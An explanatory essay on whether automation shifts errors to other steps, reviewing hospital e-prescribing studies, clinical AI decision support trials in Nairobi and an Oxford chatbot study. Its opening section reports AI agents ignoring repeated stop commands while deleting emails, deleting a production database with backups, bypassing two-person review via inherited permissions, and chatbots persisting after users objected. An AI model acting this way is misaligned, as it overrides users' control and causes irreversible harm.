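An AI agent can carry out many steps before anyone looks at the result. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 publicly documented failures in interactions between AI agents and the people who used or encountered them. They began with 3,754 records from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for 98 agent products, for records the databases had tagged as "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They then read the linked news reports and excluded 255 cases that involved no real agent, no actual harm or no failure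 in the interaction with people.

When the researchers screened 280 of the records the search had passed over, 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of the relevant ones. But none of the 23 needed a new category, so the classification seems more complete than the collection.

Two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, then grouped the descriptions into 12 kinds of failure over more than sixteen rounds. One incident could belong to several kinds. They also recorded whether a person took part in each contribution the system made (low autonomy) or the system acted on its own between points of human involvement (high autonomy). Both researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include ordinary chatbots, which were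 involved in many of the 453 low-autonomy incidents.

In 152 incidents, or 22%, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In one, an agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with reversed logic that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

In another 42 incidents, or 6%, people recognised a problem but failed to regain control when they tried to stop the system, overrule it or hand the matter to a person. Some of these systems carried on after a user objected, such as chatbots that kept making sexual advances after users had rejected them. The category also covers other failures, so at most 42 incidents involved a system carrying on after an objection.

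One of the 42 happened to a director of alignment at Meta, whose field is making AI systems do what people intend. An agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails in bulk from her Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated stop commands she sent from her phone. By the time she got to her computer and shut the program down, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

She was watching and saw the problem while most of the damage was still preventable, but she had no stop control that worked from where she was, so complacency can't explain this loss. Wang and colleagues found that users who regained control usually did so outside the interface where they gave instructions, for example by unplugging a device. They also argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt isn't a real limit, because it is only one more instruction for the system to weigh and leaves the forbidden action possible.

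Some failures happen too fast for even a working stop button to prevent them. A coding agent deleted the company PocketOS's main database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Of the 60 incidents where people could see a failure but had no real chance to prevent its effect, 54 were high-autonomy cases.

An agent can also bypass a reviewer. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited the elevated permissions of the engineer who had assigned it a bug, so it avoided the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon's two-person rule was still in force, whereas UCSF had deliberately removed its check on the robot.

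### What individual cases can settle

A well-documented case shows that a particular chain of events can happen, which may be enough to justify an inexpensive fix even if nobody knows how often it happens. Bokser recommends a warning whenever someone enters a weight far from what the child's age or last weighing would suggest. Only about 2% of girls aged 17 months weigh more than 12.9 kg, so an entry of 25 kg would have triggered the warning. Before the Cali crash, Boeing had developed software that kept the intermediate points on the map, but the aircraft that crashed didn't have it.

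Collecting more reports doesn't show how common an error is. Grissinger's *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology* describes 583 reports from Pennsylvania in which staff had bypassed a safety feature. Of these, 77% involved automated drug cabinets and 8% involved computerised ordering. The cabinets may be more dangerous, or staff may override them more often or report those errors more readily. Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues searched two years of orders and dosing alerts at a children's hospital for large overdoses, rather than relying on reports, and looked at how staff had responded to the warnings.

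Errors went unnoticed in 25% of the low-autonomy AI incidents and 16% of the high-autonomy ones. This difference is weak evidence that people supervise independent agents better, because the databases omit errors that nobody ever notices, and these may be more common when an agent works alone. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so the systems differ. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of these groups.

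The overdose also doesn't show that paper was safer. On paper, getting a drug to a patient could take up to 50 steps, according to Wachter, and staff could misread or miscopy the order along the way. Nobody knows how many such errors the UCSF software prevented in the years before it turned a one-tablet dose into 38½ tablets. Wachter thinks patients are far safer with computers than without them. He told GBH that he wouldn't go to a hospital without electronic records and bar codes, though he might avoid one that had just installed a new system.

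## Hospital studies before and after computerised ordering

Much of the real-world evidence on whether automation shifts errors to other steps comes from hospitals that replaced handwritten prescriptions with computerised ordering, where doctors enter orders for drugs and tests into software. The software makes every order legible and can fill in standard doses, but doctors still have to choose the right patient, drug and dose. By 2005, researchers had credited such systems with cutting medication errors by 17% to 81%, but few had looked for errors that the systems caused.

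### Twenty-two ways to cause an error

Koppel, Metlay and colleagues were studying stress and prescribing mistakes among junior doctors when they came across errors linked to computerised ordering. Between 2002 and 2004 they interviewed staff at a 750-bed American teaching hospital, ran focus groups, followed doctors and nurses at work and surveyed 261 junior doctors. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, published in March 2005, lists 22 ways in which the ordering system made mistakes more likely.

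The screen listed doses in the units the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose of a drug was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy kept it in 10 mg units, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors took this for the normal dose. In the survey, 73% said they had used the display within the past three months to find a low dose of a drug they rarely prescribed. Doctors who entered an order after midnight for "tomorrow" at 7 am also unintentionally delayed it by a day.

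To change a dose, doctors also had to enter the new order and cancel the old one separately, so a patient could receive both doses. Doctors could need up to 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs.

Misreading the stock list is a new error, like the leftover unit behind the 2013 overdose. Double orders were possible on paper too, but the separate screens probably made them easier to miss. Checking may also have weakened. Allergy warnings appeared only after a doctor had placed the order, and doctors said this encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists.

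The main objection to the study, which Koppel and colleagues acknowledged, is that it did not measure whether total errors rose or fell. Their survey asked about risky situations, they had no comparison with paper ordering, and the hospital's pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. The frequencies are also less dramatic than the abstract's statement that three-quarters of the doctors had observed each risk. Depending on the problem, between 51% and 92% had encountered it at least once in three months, and between 22% and 55% at least a few times a week.

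Critics added that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital had since stopped using it. These are good reasons not to generalise from its particular screens, but double orders appeared again more than a decade later in a different company's software.

### Two adult hospitals in Sydney

In *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues (2012) counted prescribing errors before and after three wards at two Australian teaching hospitals switched from paper to software. Three other wards at one of the hospitals stayed on paper. Pharmacists who did not work for the hospitals reviewed the drug charts from 3,291 admissions across both periods. They separated procedural errors, such as incomplete or illegible orders, from clinical errors, such as a wrong drug or dose.

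They also marked an error as system-related if the software's design had contributed to it and another cause, such as ignorance of the drug, was unlikely. An example is an unsuitable drug that sat next to the likely choice in a drop-down menu. Pooling the counts from the three wards gives these rates:

| Errors per admission | On paper | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 3.03 | 0.25 |
| Clinical, not system-related | 1.02 | 0.83 |
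| Clinical, system-related | none | 0.56 |
| All | 4.06 | 1.64 |

Total errors fell by 58% to 66% in each of the three wards that switched to computerised ordering. They fell by 11% to 20% in the wards that stayed on paper, which could have been chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer procedural errors.

Clinical errors rose from 25% to 85% of all errors, but their share would have reached 80% even if the clinical error rate had not changed. Most of the increase in share therefore came from a fall in the rate of other errors.

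Computerised ordering also introduced new, system-related errors. The clinical error rate rose by about a third, though the rise was statistically significant only in the smallest ward. Without the system-related errors, the rate would have fallen by about a fifth. These errors made up 35% of the errors that remained.

Some kinds of mistake became more common because the software added new ways of making them. At one hospital, orders for the wrong strength of a drug rose from 0.06 to 0.24 per admission, but fell to 0.01 if system-related errors are excluded. At the other, orders for the wrong route, such as an injection instead of a tablet, rose from 0.11 to 0.17 per admission, but fell to 0.01 without the system-related errors. The two hospitals had different software, and each had few of the system-related errors that were common at the other. This suggests that the errors came from particular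 menus and could be reduced by changing those menus, for instance by listing the most common option first.

Patients were probably safer overall. Serious errors, meaning those likely to cause at least a longer stay or lasting harm, fell by 44% in wards using software and by 17% in wards using paper. Only 11 of the 358 system-related errors were serious. These results don't fit the idea that automation leaves fewer but more critical errors.

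On the wards that used paper, the rate of wrongly timed orders rose from 0.12 to 0.26 per admission, probably because a new national paper chart required doctors to specify exact times and many didn't comply. If these wards had switched to software in the same period, people might have blamed it for the increase.

Timing errors rose even more at the hospital without comparison wards, from 0.03 to 0.26 per admission. The software there scheduled morning doses of the diabetes drug metformin for 8 am, and doctors were supposed to change the time to 7 am so that patients took it with breakfast. Westbrook and colleagues thought the software's design was the likely cause, but they did not include these 120 errors in the 358 they classed as system-related. Adding them would raise the system-related share from 35% to 46%, so the share depends heavily on which errors reviewers count as system-related.

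### A trial in a children's hospital

In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (2022), Westbrook, Li and colleagues studied a 310-bed children's hospital in New South Wales that was about to introduce ordering software. The hospital wanted the software on every ward, so the researchers could not keep some wards on paper permanently. Instead, they ran a stepped-wedge trial, randomising the order in which eight groups of wards switched, one group a week. On most days of the trial some wards used paper and others software, so a hospital-wide change, such as an influx of sicker children, should not be mistaken for an effect of the software.

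Pharmacists then reviewed 35,260 orders from the trial and from a follow-up a year later. In the first 70 days, the software made no clear difference to the overall rate of clinical errors, which was an estimated 5% higher than on paper. But potentially harmful errors, those that could cause at least temporary harm needing treatment, rose by 62%. A year after the switch, clinical errors were 36% below the rate on paper, and potentially harmful errors had returned to roughly their rate on paper.

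The individual kinds of error changed in different ways, as these adjusted figures show:

| Kind of error | First 70 days, compared with paper | One year later, compared with paper |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 22% more | 21% fewer |
| Wrong route | 65% more | 56% fewer |
| Wrong frequency | No clear change | 53% fewer |
| Duplicate drug | 82% more | 48% more |

Duplicate orders were the exception to the later improvement. The pharmacists thought that doctors who wanted to correct an order often typed a new one and forgot to stop the old one, as Koppel and colleagues had described. This comes close to an error shift, because software that made standard orders easier to write seems to have made them harder to replace. To confirm this, researchers would need to know how often doctors needed to cancel an order and how often they failed to do so. Duplicates could also arise because some drugs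 stayed on paper charts, so the same drug could appear both on paper and in the computer system.

The trial's records contained evidence that staff had detected 9.3% of the errors on paper, 15.4% in the first 70 days of software and 17.3% a year later. Based on the unadjusted error rates, undetected errors per 100 orders rose from about 13.2 to 14.9, then fell to 9.7. Staff apparently did not become less watchful, but the detection rates include only detections that left a trace in the record, and software may preserve such traces better than paper.

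The evidence that the software caused the initial rise in dangerous errors is stronger than the evidence that it caused the later improvement, because the initial comparison used random assignment. The follow-up had no wards left on paper, so something else could have contributed to the improvement, although the researchers knew of no other major drug-safety measure that year. They also found little difference in actual harm to children during the trial, with 1.45 harmful errors per 1,000 orders on paper and 1.55 with software. Those rates are based on only 14 and 26 errors, and the researchers didn't assess actual harm at the one-year follow-up.

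### The software's share after four years

*Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the potentially harmful errors from this hospital and added a sample from four years after the switch. Two pharmacists judged whether the software had probably contributed to each error. They could re-enter orders in a test version to see how the error might have happened. The table also includes the rate for paper orders from the earlier trial.

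| Period | Potentially harmful errors per 100 orders | Of these, technology-related | Technology-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 3.66 | not assessed | not assessed |
| First 70 days | 4.70 | 1.47 | 31% |
| One year | 3.37 | 0.87 | 26% |
| Four years | 2.57 | 1.11 | 43% |

Technology-related errors made up 31% of all errors in the first 70 days and 43% in the fourth year. Their share rose even though their rate fell, because other errors declined faster.

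The rise from 26% to 43% after the first year is less clear. The share would have reached 37% even if the rate of technology-related errors had stayed at 0.87 per 100 orders, because other errors became less common. That fall accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase. The remaining third reflects a rise in the technology-related rate from 0.87 to 1.11, which may be chance, because the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap.

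System-related errors in children's orders were more dangerous than those in the adult hospitals. In the fourth year, the software contributed to 22 of the 28 errors that could have caused major harm or death. Errors of that severity were still less frequent than on paper, at 0.26 per 100 orders compared with 0.56, though the four-year gap may make the comparison unfair.

The most common cause in every period was working differently than on paper, particularly ordering a drug without first looking at the patient's current drug list. Doctors often did this when picking a ready-made set of orders, which limited their view of the list. The same problem occurs when one doctor has a chart open, another changes it, and the first signs new orders without refreshing the screen.

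Practice alone did not get rid of these errors. Raban and colleagues suggest this may be partly because new junior doctors arrive each year. The team entered all 428 technology-related errors into the 2021 version of the software. Its guidance and warnings should prevent about a third of these errors if doctors use them as intended.

Other hospitals report similar shares. Raban and colleagues cite a review of 14 studies in which technology-related errors made up a median of 26% of prescribing errors, and as much as 77% in one study. Definitions differ so much that the figures are hard to compare.

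### Whether nurses made more errors

If automating prescriptions moved errors to later steps, those errors should appear when nurses prepare and give the drugs. *Changes in medication administration error rates* (Westbrook, Sunderland and colleagues, 2020) tested this at two adult teaching hospitals in Sydney. Trained observers followed nurses through 7,451 drug administrations without seeing the patients' charts, and the researchers later compared what the nurses gave with what the doctors had ordered. Three wards switched from paper to software during the study, and three stayed on paper.

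Before the change to computerised ordering, 30% of drug administrations contained at least one clinical error, often a wrong time or an injection given too fast. In the wards that got the software, errors fell by 4.2 per 100 administrations relative to the wards on paper, mostly because of better timing. The true reduction could plausibly have been as small as 0.2 per 100. The proportion of administrations with a potentially serious error fell by 56%. There was no sign that errors had shifted onto nurses.

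The observers also recorded whether nurses followed ten safety procedures, such as checking the patient's identity and having a colleague check an infusion pump. At the start, nurses skipped at least one procedure in 74% of administrations. The software made no significant difference overall, although nurses became slightly more likely to read the drug's label. This is some evidence against complacency, but compliance was already so poor that it had limited room to get worse.

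The results from the children's hospital look more like error shift. In *Stepped-Wedge Cluster RCT to Assess the Effects of an Electronic Medication System*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 284 nurses giving 4,555 doses as wards switched to the electronic system in random order. The overall error rate did not change significantly, but errors rose by 29% for intravenous infusions and 38% for intravenous injections.

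The likely reason is that the software forced doctors to specify how a nurse should give an intravenous drug, for example as a single quick injection, and nurses often gave it another way. The observers counted a departure from the order as an error, so some nurses may have worked exactly as before and been recorded as making errors only because the order now contained an extra instruction. These departures were worse for patients only if the doctor's choice was better than the nurse's habit. The study found no increase in harm, but it lasted only 70 days and its estimate was very imprecise.

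### Counting wrong-patient orders automatically

Audits and observation are slow and expensive. Ordering software makes a cheaper method possible for one kind of mistake, which is entering an order for the wrong patient. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, reviewed 15 American studies of such methods. The most common one searches the ordering log for three events in sequence:

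1. A clinician places an order for a patient.
2. The clinician withdraws it within 10 minutes.
3. The same clinician enters it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

About 76% of the sequences found this way are real wrong-patient orders. Clinicians place more than 99.9% of orders for the right patient, but even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 2,500 wrong-patient orders a year in a British teaching hospital that places 2.5 million orders a year.

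Automatic counts can find errors that audits are likely to miss. An order in the wrong patient's chart may look reasonable to a reviewer, and the pharmacists in the 2012 Sydney study found only one wrong-patient order in 1,923 admissions before the software arrived. The counts can also be used to test popular explanations for these errors. Other studies found that letting clinicians keep several patients' charts open at once did not increase wrong-patient orders, although some clinicians blame it for them.

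The measure's main weakness is that it counts only mistakes that clinicians notice and correct themselves within minutes. It misses a mistake that the clinician never notices, notices after half an hour, or learns about from a pharmacist. It also misses orders for the wrong drug or dose when the patient is right.

The count therefore depends on both the error rate and the detection rate. Suppose doctors place 100 wrong-patient orders a month and catch 60 of them within 10 minutes. If they start checking less carefully and catch only 45, the count falls by a quarter. A hospital might mistake this for an improvement, although its doctors would be missing 15 more wrong orders a month.

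A broader method counts orders that staff withdraw and label as mistakes. In one of the studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists made nearly half of these withdrawals, so this method picks up errors that the 10-minute rule misses. Hospitals using it found between 210 and 490 such orders per 100,000. The audit at the Australian children's hospital found more than 11,000 clinical errors per 100,000 orders in every period. The patients and definitions differ, but a gap this large suggests that staff withdraw and label only a small minority of wrong orders.

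Neither method can show whether computerised ordering increased wrong-patient errors, because there is no log of the paper orders that doctors crossed out. The methods are better suited to comparing two versions of the same software.

### Other explanations for a change

Comparison with wards that stay on paper helps to rule out the effects of other changes made at the same time, but hospitals rarely choose at random which wards get the software. In the 2012 study, the first ward was chosen partly because it had a willing clinical leader, who may have made the software work better there than it would elsewhere.

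Results can depend on how long after the switch researchers count errors again. The 2012 researchers did so between 10 and 28 weeks after it and found more clinical errors. Results at the children's hospital looked worse than before in the first 70 days but better after a year. Part of the increase at the adult hospitals may therefore have come from doctors still learning the software, and a later count might have shown a decline.

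The 2012 study gives clinical errors per admission. That rate could rise if doctors wrote more orders for each patient once ordering was electronic, even if they were no more likely to get any single order wrong. The later studies at the children's hospital avoid this problem by counting errors per 100 orders.

Software can also change how many errors people notice. An auditor may miss a wrong dose in an illegible paper order but will notice it on a screen. This would make clinical errors appear to increase when doctors move from paper to software, and no choice of comparison ward would correct for it.

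This difficulty is greater in studies that rely on errors documented by hospitals. *The Impact of Automation of Systems on Medical Errors*, published in *Information Systems Research*, followed several wards at two hospitals for three years as they gradually automated their methods of preventing errors. Following several wards over time makes it easier to separate the effect of each addition from general trends. The study found that training staff in quality management and automating control systems complemented each other in reducing errors of interpretation. This suggests that the software's effect can depend on what staff know, but it doesn't show whether errors moved from one step to another.

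The researchers expected the greatest benefit from automating the recording and observation of what staff do. Such automation could also lead hospitals to document more errors, which would hide part of any real decline. Li and colleagues' audit found incident reports for hardly any prescribing errors, so even a small change in reporting habits could affect the number of reports more than a large change in the number of errors.

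Recent work has not resolved these problems. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a systematic review, concludes that electronic systems modestly reduce errors in giving drugs. It bases this conclusion on two Australian studies, one of which is the 2020 study by Westbrook and colleagues, so it adds only one study to the evidence.

*Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting for Children and Young People* looks at errors that persist under electronic prescribing. When pharmacists helped write orders for children admitted through the emergency department, they prevented about one error for every two patients. Giving doctors an accurate drug history prepared by a pharmacist reduced errors by much less, and doctors who had this history still often failed to reconcile new orders with the drugs the child was already taking.

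## Studies that count errors at each step of a task

Most of the hospital studies counted errors in finished orders. A wrong dose could have come from an outdated patient weight, an arithmetic mistake or a mistyped figure, and the order alone rarely shows which. To find out whether a calculator makes people careless with its inputs, researchers would need to give people the same cases with and without it, and count errors separately in gathering the facts, entering them, doing the calculation and interpreting the result.

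The closest studies of people cover only part of that design. None counts all four kinds of error with and without a tool that does only the arithmetic. Some automate information gathering as well as the arithmetic, and the largest tested software that comments on a clinician's work but does none of it.

### Finding the facts for a risk score

Doctors use the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score to estimate the risk of stroke in people with certain irregular heart rhythms. They give points for age, sex, heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, earlier clots or strokes, and diseased arteries. Adding the points is easy, but the facts behind them can be scattered across years of notes.

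*Quality Improvement in the Preoperative Evaluation* (van Giersbergen, Korsten and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of scoring 224 patients who came to a Dutch hospital for a preoperative check. Three physicians split the patients among themselves and scored them by hand, while a program scored all 224 by searching their records. Where the two scores differed, the researchers went back to the record and decided which items the physician and the program had each missed.

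| Item | Missed by physicians | Missed by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 80 | 1 |
| Heart failure | 42 | 12 |
| High blood pressure | 34 | 1 |
| Diseased arteries | 20 | 13 |
| Clots and strokes | 17 | 0 |
| Age or sex | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 197 | 27 |

The physicians rarely got age or sex wrong. Most of their errors involved illnesses that they had to identify from notes, measurements and test results. A calculator that only added up the points would have left all 197 of these errors in place. Mistakes in gathering information would then account for nearly every wrong score, even if the physicians were no more careless than before.

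The comparison probably makes the program look better than it is. The researchers could see its answers when they settled the disagreements, and they did not recheck patients on whom both sides agreed. The program also treated a fasting blood sugar above 6 mmol/L as a sign of diabetes. The usual diagnostic threshold is 7, which may explain some of the 80 misses. Few of the errors would have changed anyone's treatment, since both scores put 207 of the 224 patients in the same group for managing blood thinners.

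### Checking facts that software has found

In the Dutch study, the physicians worked separately from the program. In two other experiments, people confirmed or corrected facts that software had pulled from patient records.

Quennelle, Douillet and colleagues (2023), in *The Smart Data Extractor*, collected 20 facts about each of 79 patients at a Paris children's hospital to calculate a risk score for a heart procedure. A research assistant and a cardiologist each filled in forms for about half the patients by hand. For the other half, they used software that suggested values and showed the sentences they came from. The two users made 163 errors by hand and 46 with the software, or about 10% and 3% of the facts. They also worked about twice as fast with the software. But only two people took part, and one of them had set up the software's search rules. The researchers looked for errors by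 comparing the two versions of each patient's form, so they could not detect facts that both users had missed.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Efficacy of the Data Entry Process for Clinical Research*, ran a larger experiment at a children's hospital in Shanghai. They randomly assigned 24 people with medical or research backgrounds to fill in forms about 120 patients, either by hand or by checking forms that software had already filled in. The figures for people are medians:

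| Correct answers | By hand | Software alone | People checking the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease forms | 90.4% | 92.8% | 97.2% |
| Pneumonia forms | 84.2% | 84.2% | 92.2% |

On the heart disease forms, the software alone got 7.2% of answers wrong. After people checked its work, 2.8% were wrong, a net reduction of about 60%.

The pneumonia figures are harder to interpret because the totals and the detailed results seem to conflict. Overall, the checkers beat the software by eight percentage points, which suggests that they halved its errors. But Han and colleagues also give results for three kinds of question, and on each of them the checkers beat the software by no more than 1.4 points. If the detailed figures are right, people caught hardly any of the software's errors on these forms.

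Across both sets of forms, the checkers' answers contained 1,727 errors. In 71% of these, the software had entered a wrong answer and the person did not change it. In the other 29%, the person changed the software's answer to a wrong one. Han and colleagues attribute most of the uncorrected errors to over-reliance on the software.

That may overstate the problem. People working by hand got 10% of the heart disease answers and 16% of the pneumonia answers wrong, so some of the questions were difficult. A checker who didn't know the answer might leave a wrong entry alone without trusting the software much. To isolate over-reliance, the researchers would have to compare how often each group answered incorrectly on the questions the software got wrong. The 71% is also a share of a smaller total, because the prefilled forms had about 70% fewer errors for heart disease and half as many for pneumonia.

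Han and colleagues suggest having the software fill in a separate copy of the form, which someone else would compare with the human version. The person gathering the facts would not see the software's answers and so could not copy its mistakes, but the hospital would lose the time that prefilled forms save.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The most detailed comparison of errors at each step comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested AI Consult at these clinics in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for mistakes in a clinician's notes and decisions.

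Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the patient's history or the diagnosis, the software sends everything written so far to the model. The clinician then sees one of three signals. Green means no concerns, yellow is advice the clinician can open or ignore, and red is a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a toddler with uncomplicated diarrhoea, then removed it after a red warning. The clinician still takes the history, makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment.

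From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For clinicians without access, the tool ran in the background but hid its warnings, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

To count errors, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know that the study was about an AI tool. They gave each visit a mark from 1 to 5 for history-taking, investigations (the choice of tests), diagnosis and treatment, and a mark of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results leave out the first month, when clinicians were getting used to the tool. The error rates below are approximate, worked out from the published reductions:

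| Step | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% |

These results are evidence against an error shift. History-taking errors fell the most, and errors at the three later steps fell too. If clinicians had begun to rely on the software to catch their mistakes, they might have asked fewer questions or examined patients less carefully, which would have increased history-taking errors. Investigation errors made up 24% of all errors with AI Consult and 23% without it, but only because other errors fell proportionally more.

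AI Consult comments on every step, including the history. The study therefore can't show what happens at steps without software help, which is where theories of automation predict problems.

On the scale for investigations, a missing test earned a 1 or 2, which counted as an error, but an unjustified test earned at least a 3, which did not. A tool that prompts clinicians to order missing tests could also lead them to order too many, and the 10.3% reduction would not reflect this.

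The doctors separately marked 25 specific types of failure, including unjustified tests. Six types were slightly more common with AI Consult. Korom and colleagues write that none was more common, but they mean that no increase was statistically significant. Unjustified tests rose from 13.9% to 15.8% of visits, and the data are compatible with anything from a 4% fall to a 35% rise. Wrong doses of otherwise suitable drugs, the failure closest to the dosing example, rose from 13.7% to 14.1%. Unsuitable drugs fell from 59.4% to 52.3%, and likely wrong main diagnoses fell from 26.5% to 23.2%.

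The raters also saw only what clinicians had written. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. If a detail is missing from the history, the clinician may never have asked about it, or may have asked and not written down the answer. Some of the 31.8% reduction may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better questions. This explanation is weaker for treatment, where the raters judged whether the drugs suited the patient, although fuller notes can also make a prescription easier to justify.

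Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference between groups rather than create a false one, but a preference for longer notes shared by the raters could create a false one. When the researchers accounted for each clinician seeing many patients, the reduction in history-taking errors shrank to 25%, and the reduction in investigation errors could have been due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters.

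### How clinicians' response to warnings changed

At the start, between 35% and 40% of visits by clinicians with AI Consult ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as for clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. Some clinicians saw the warnings too late, either because the software had slowed down under heavy use or because they wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

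Penda sped up the software and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. It also appointed a colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20% in the group with AI Consult and stayed at 40% in the other group. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been chance. Afterwards, they were 12.7% lower.

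Clinicians also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of visits in which the first check of any step came back red fell from 45% to 35% with AI Consult, and stayed between 45% and 50% without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned from the warnings to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the model was less likely to flag.

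If Penda's clinicians did learn, this is the opposite of the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in plant operators. This may be because the clinicians kept doing the work themselves, and eleven weeks is also a short time for a skill to fade. But the tenth of clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved were getting worse again by the end.

The green signal could still encourage omission errors. The raters found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the last check of the treatment was green, so a clinician who took green as proof that the treatment was right would often have been wrong. Staff reported three cases in which AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course, including one where a patient in early pregnancy received an unsuitable drug. These clinicians might have made the same mistakes without the tool. The tool also ran silently for the other group, so researchers could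 look for complacency by comparing the two groups' error rates in visits where the first check was green.

The extra checking took time. Clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for clinicians without it. Most of the difference was in visits with many checks.

### A later trial with patient outcomes

Although the notes contained fewer errors, Korom and colleagues found no clear difference in how patients felt eight days later. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed up with a larger effort to measure outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician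 decisions in real-world primary care trial*, but several of the researchers worked for Penda.

The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. However, the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and only 401 to the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI Consult helps patients recover, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

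Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and judged whether the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the notes were satisfactory. For each, the odds of a satisfactory rating were about 70% higher when the clinician had used AI Consult. This agrees with the earlier finding that errors fell at several steps at once.

Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference, however, in specific decisions, namely whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure or referred malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could easily have missed a benefit. Still, the results add to the suspicion that AI Consult improves what clinicians write more than what they do.

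One result went in the opposite direction: clinicians with AI Consult classified 50% of the relevant patients as being at risk of diabetes, compared with 54% in the other group. This could be a small shift in where errors occur, if the warnings drew attention away from diabetes. It could equally be chance, since it was one of nine such comparisons. The trial also did not establish that the extra patients in the other group were really at risk.

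Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and judged 92% to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases. At least 289 of these must have been partial responses, because full acceptances and refusals total only 427. Clinicians seem to have followed only parts of good advice, which is closer to under-reliance than to automation bias.

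This trial began four days after the first study ended. Some clinicians in the group without AI Consult may have used the tool a few weeks earlier and still remembered what they had learned from it, which would make the two groups look more alike.

### What gets lost between a patient and a model

Members of the public who ask a chatbot about their health have to work out which symptoms matter and what to write down, which clinicians who use AI Consult already know. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) studied this step in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to public interactions*, an experiment led by the University of Oxford. They gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group could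 use any source they liked.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

On both questions, the control group did at least as well as the people who had access to a model. The models could identify the right conditions, but having access to a model did not help people identify them.

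In the transcripts, participants often omitted details that the model needed, and the models sometimes misread what people told them. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of its conversations, well below its accuracy when given the whole scenario. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The correct suggestions often came alongside wrong ones, and participants had little basis for choosing between them.

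In this study, errors in the steps left to people cancelled most of the benefit of a very accurate automated step. The control group also struggled to identify the conditions, so this is not an error shift. The result shows that a model's accuracy on complete, well-written cases is a poor guide to how well a person will do with it. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

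### The same steps inside AI systems

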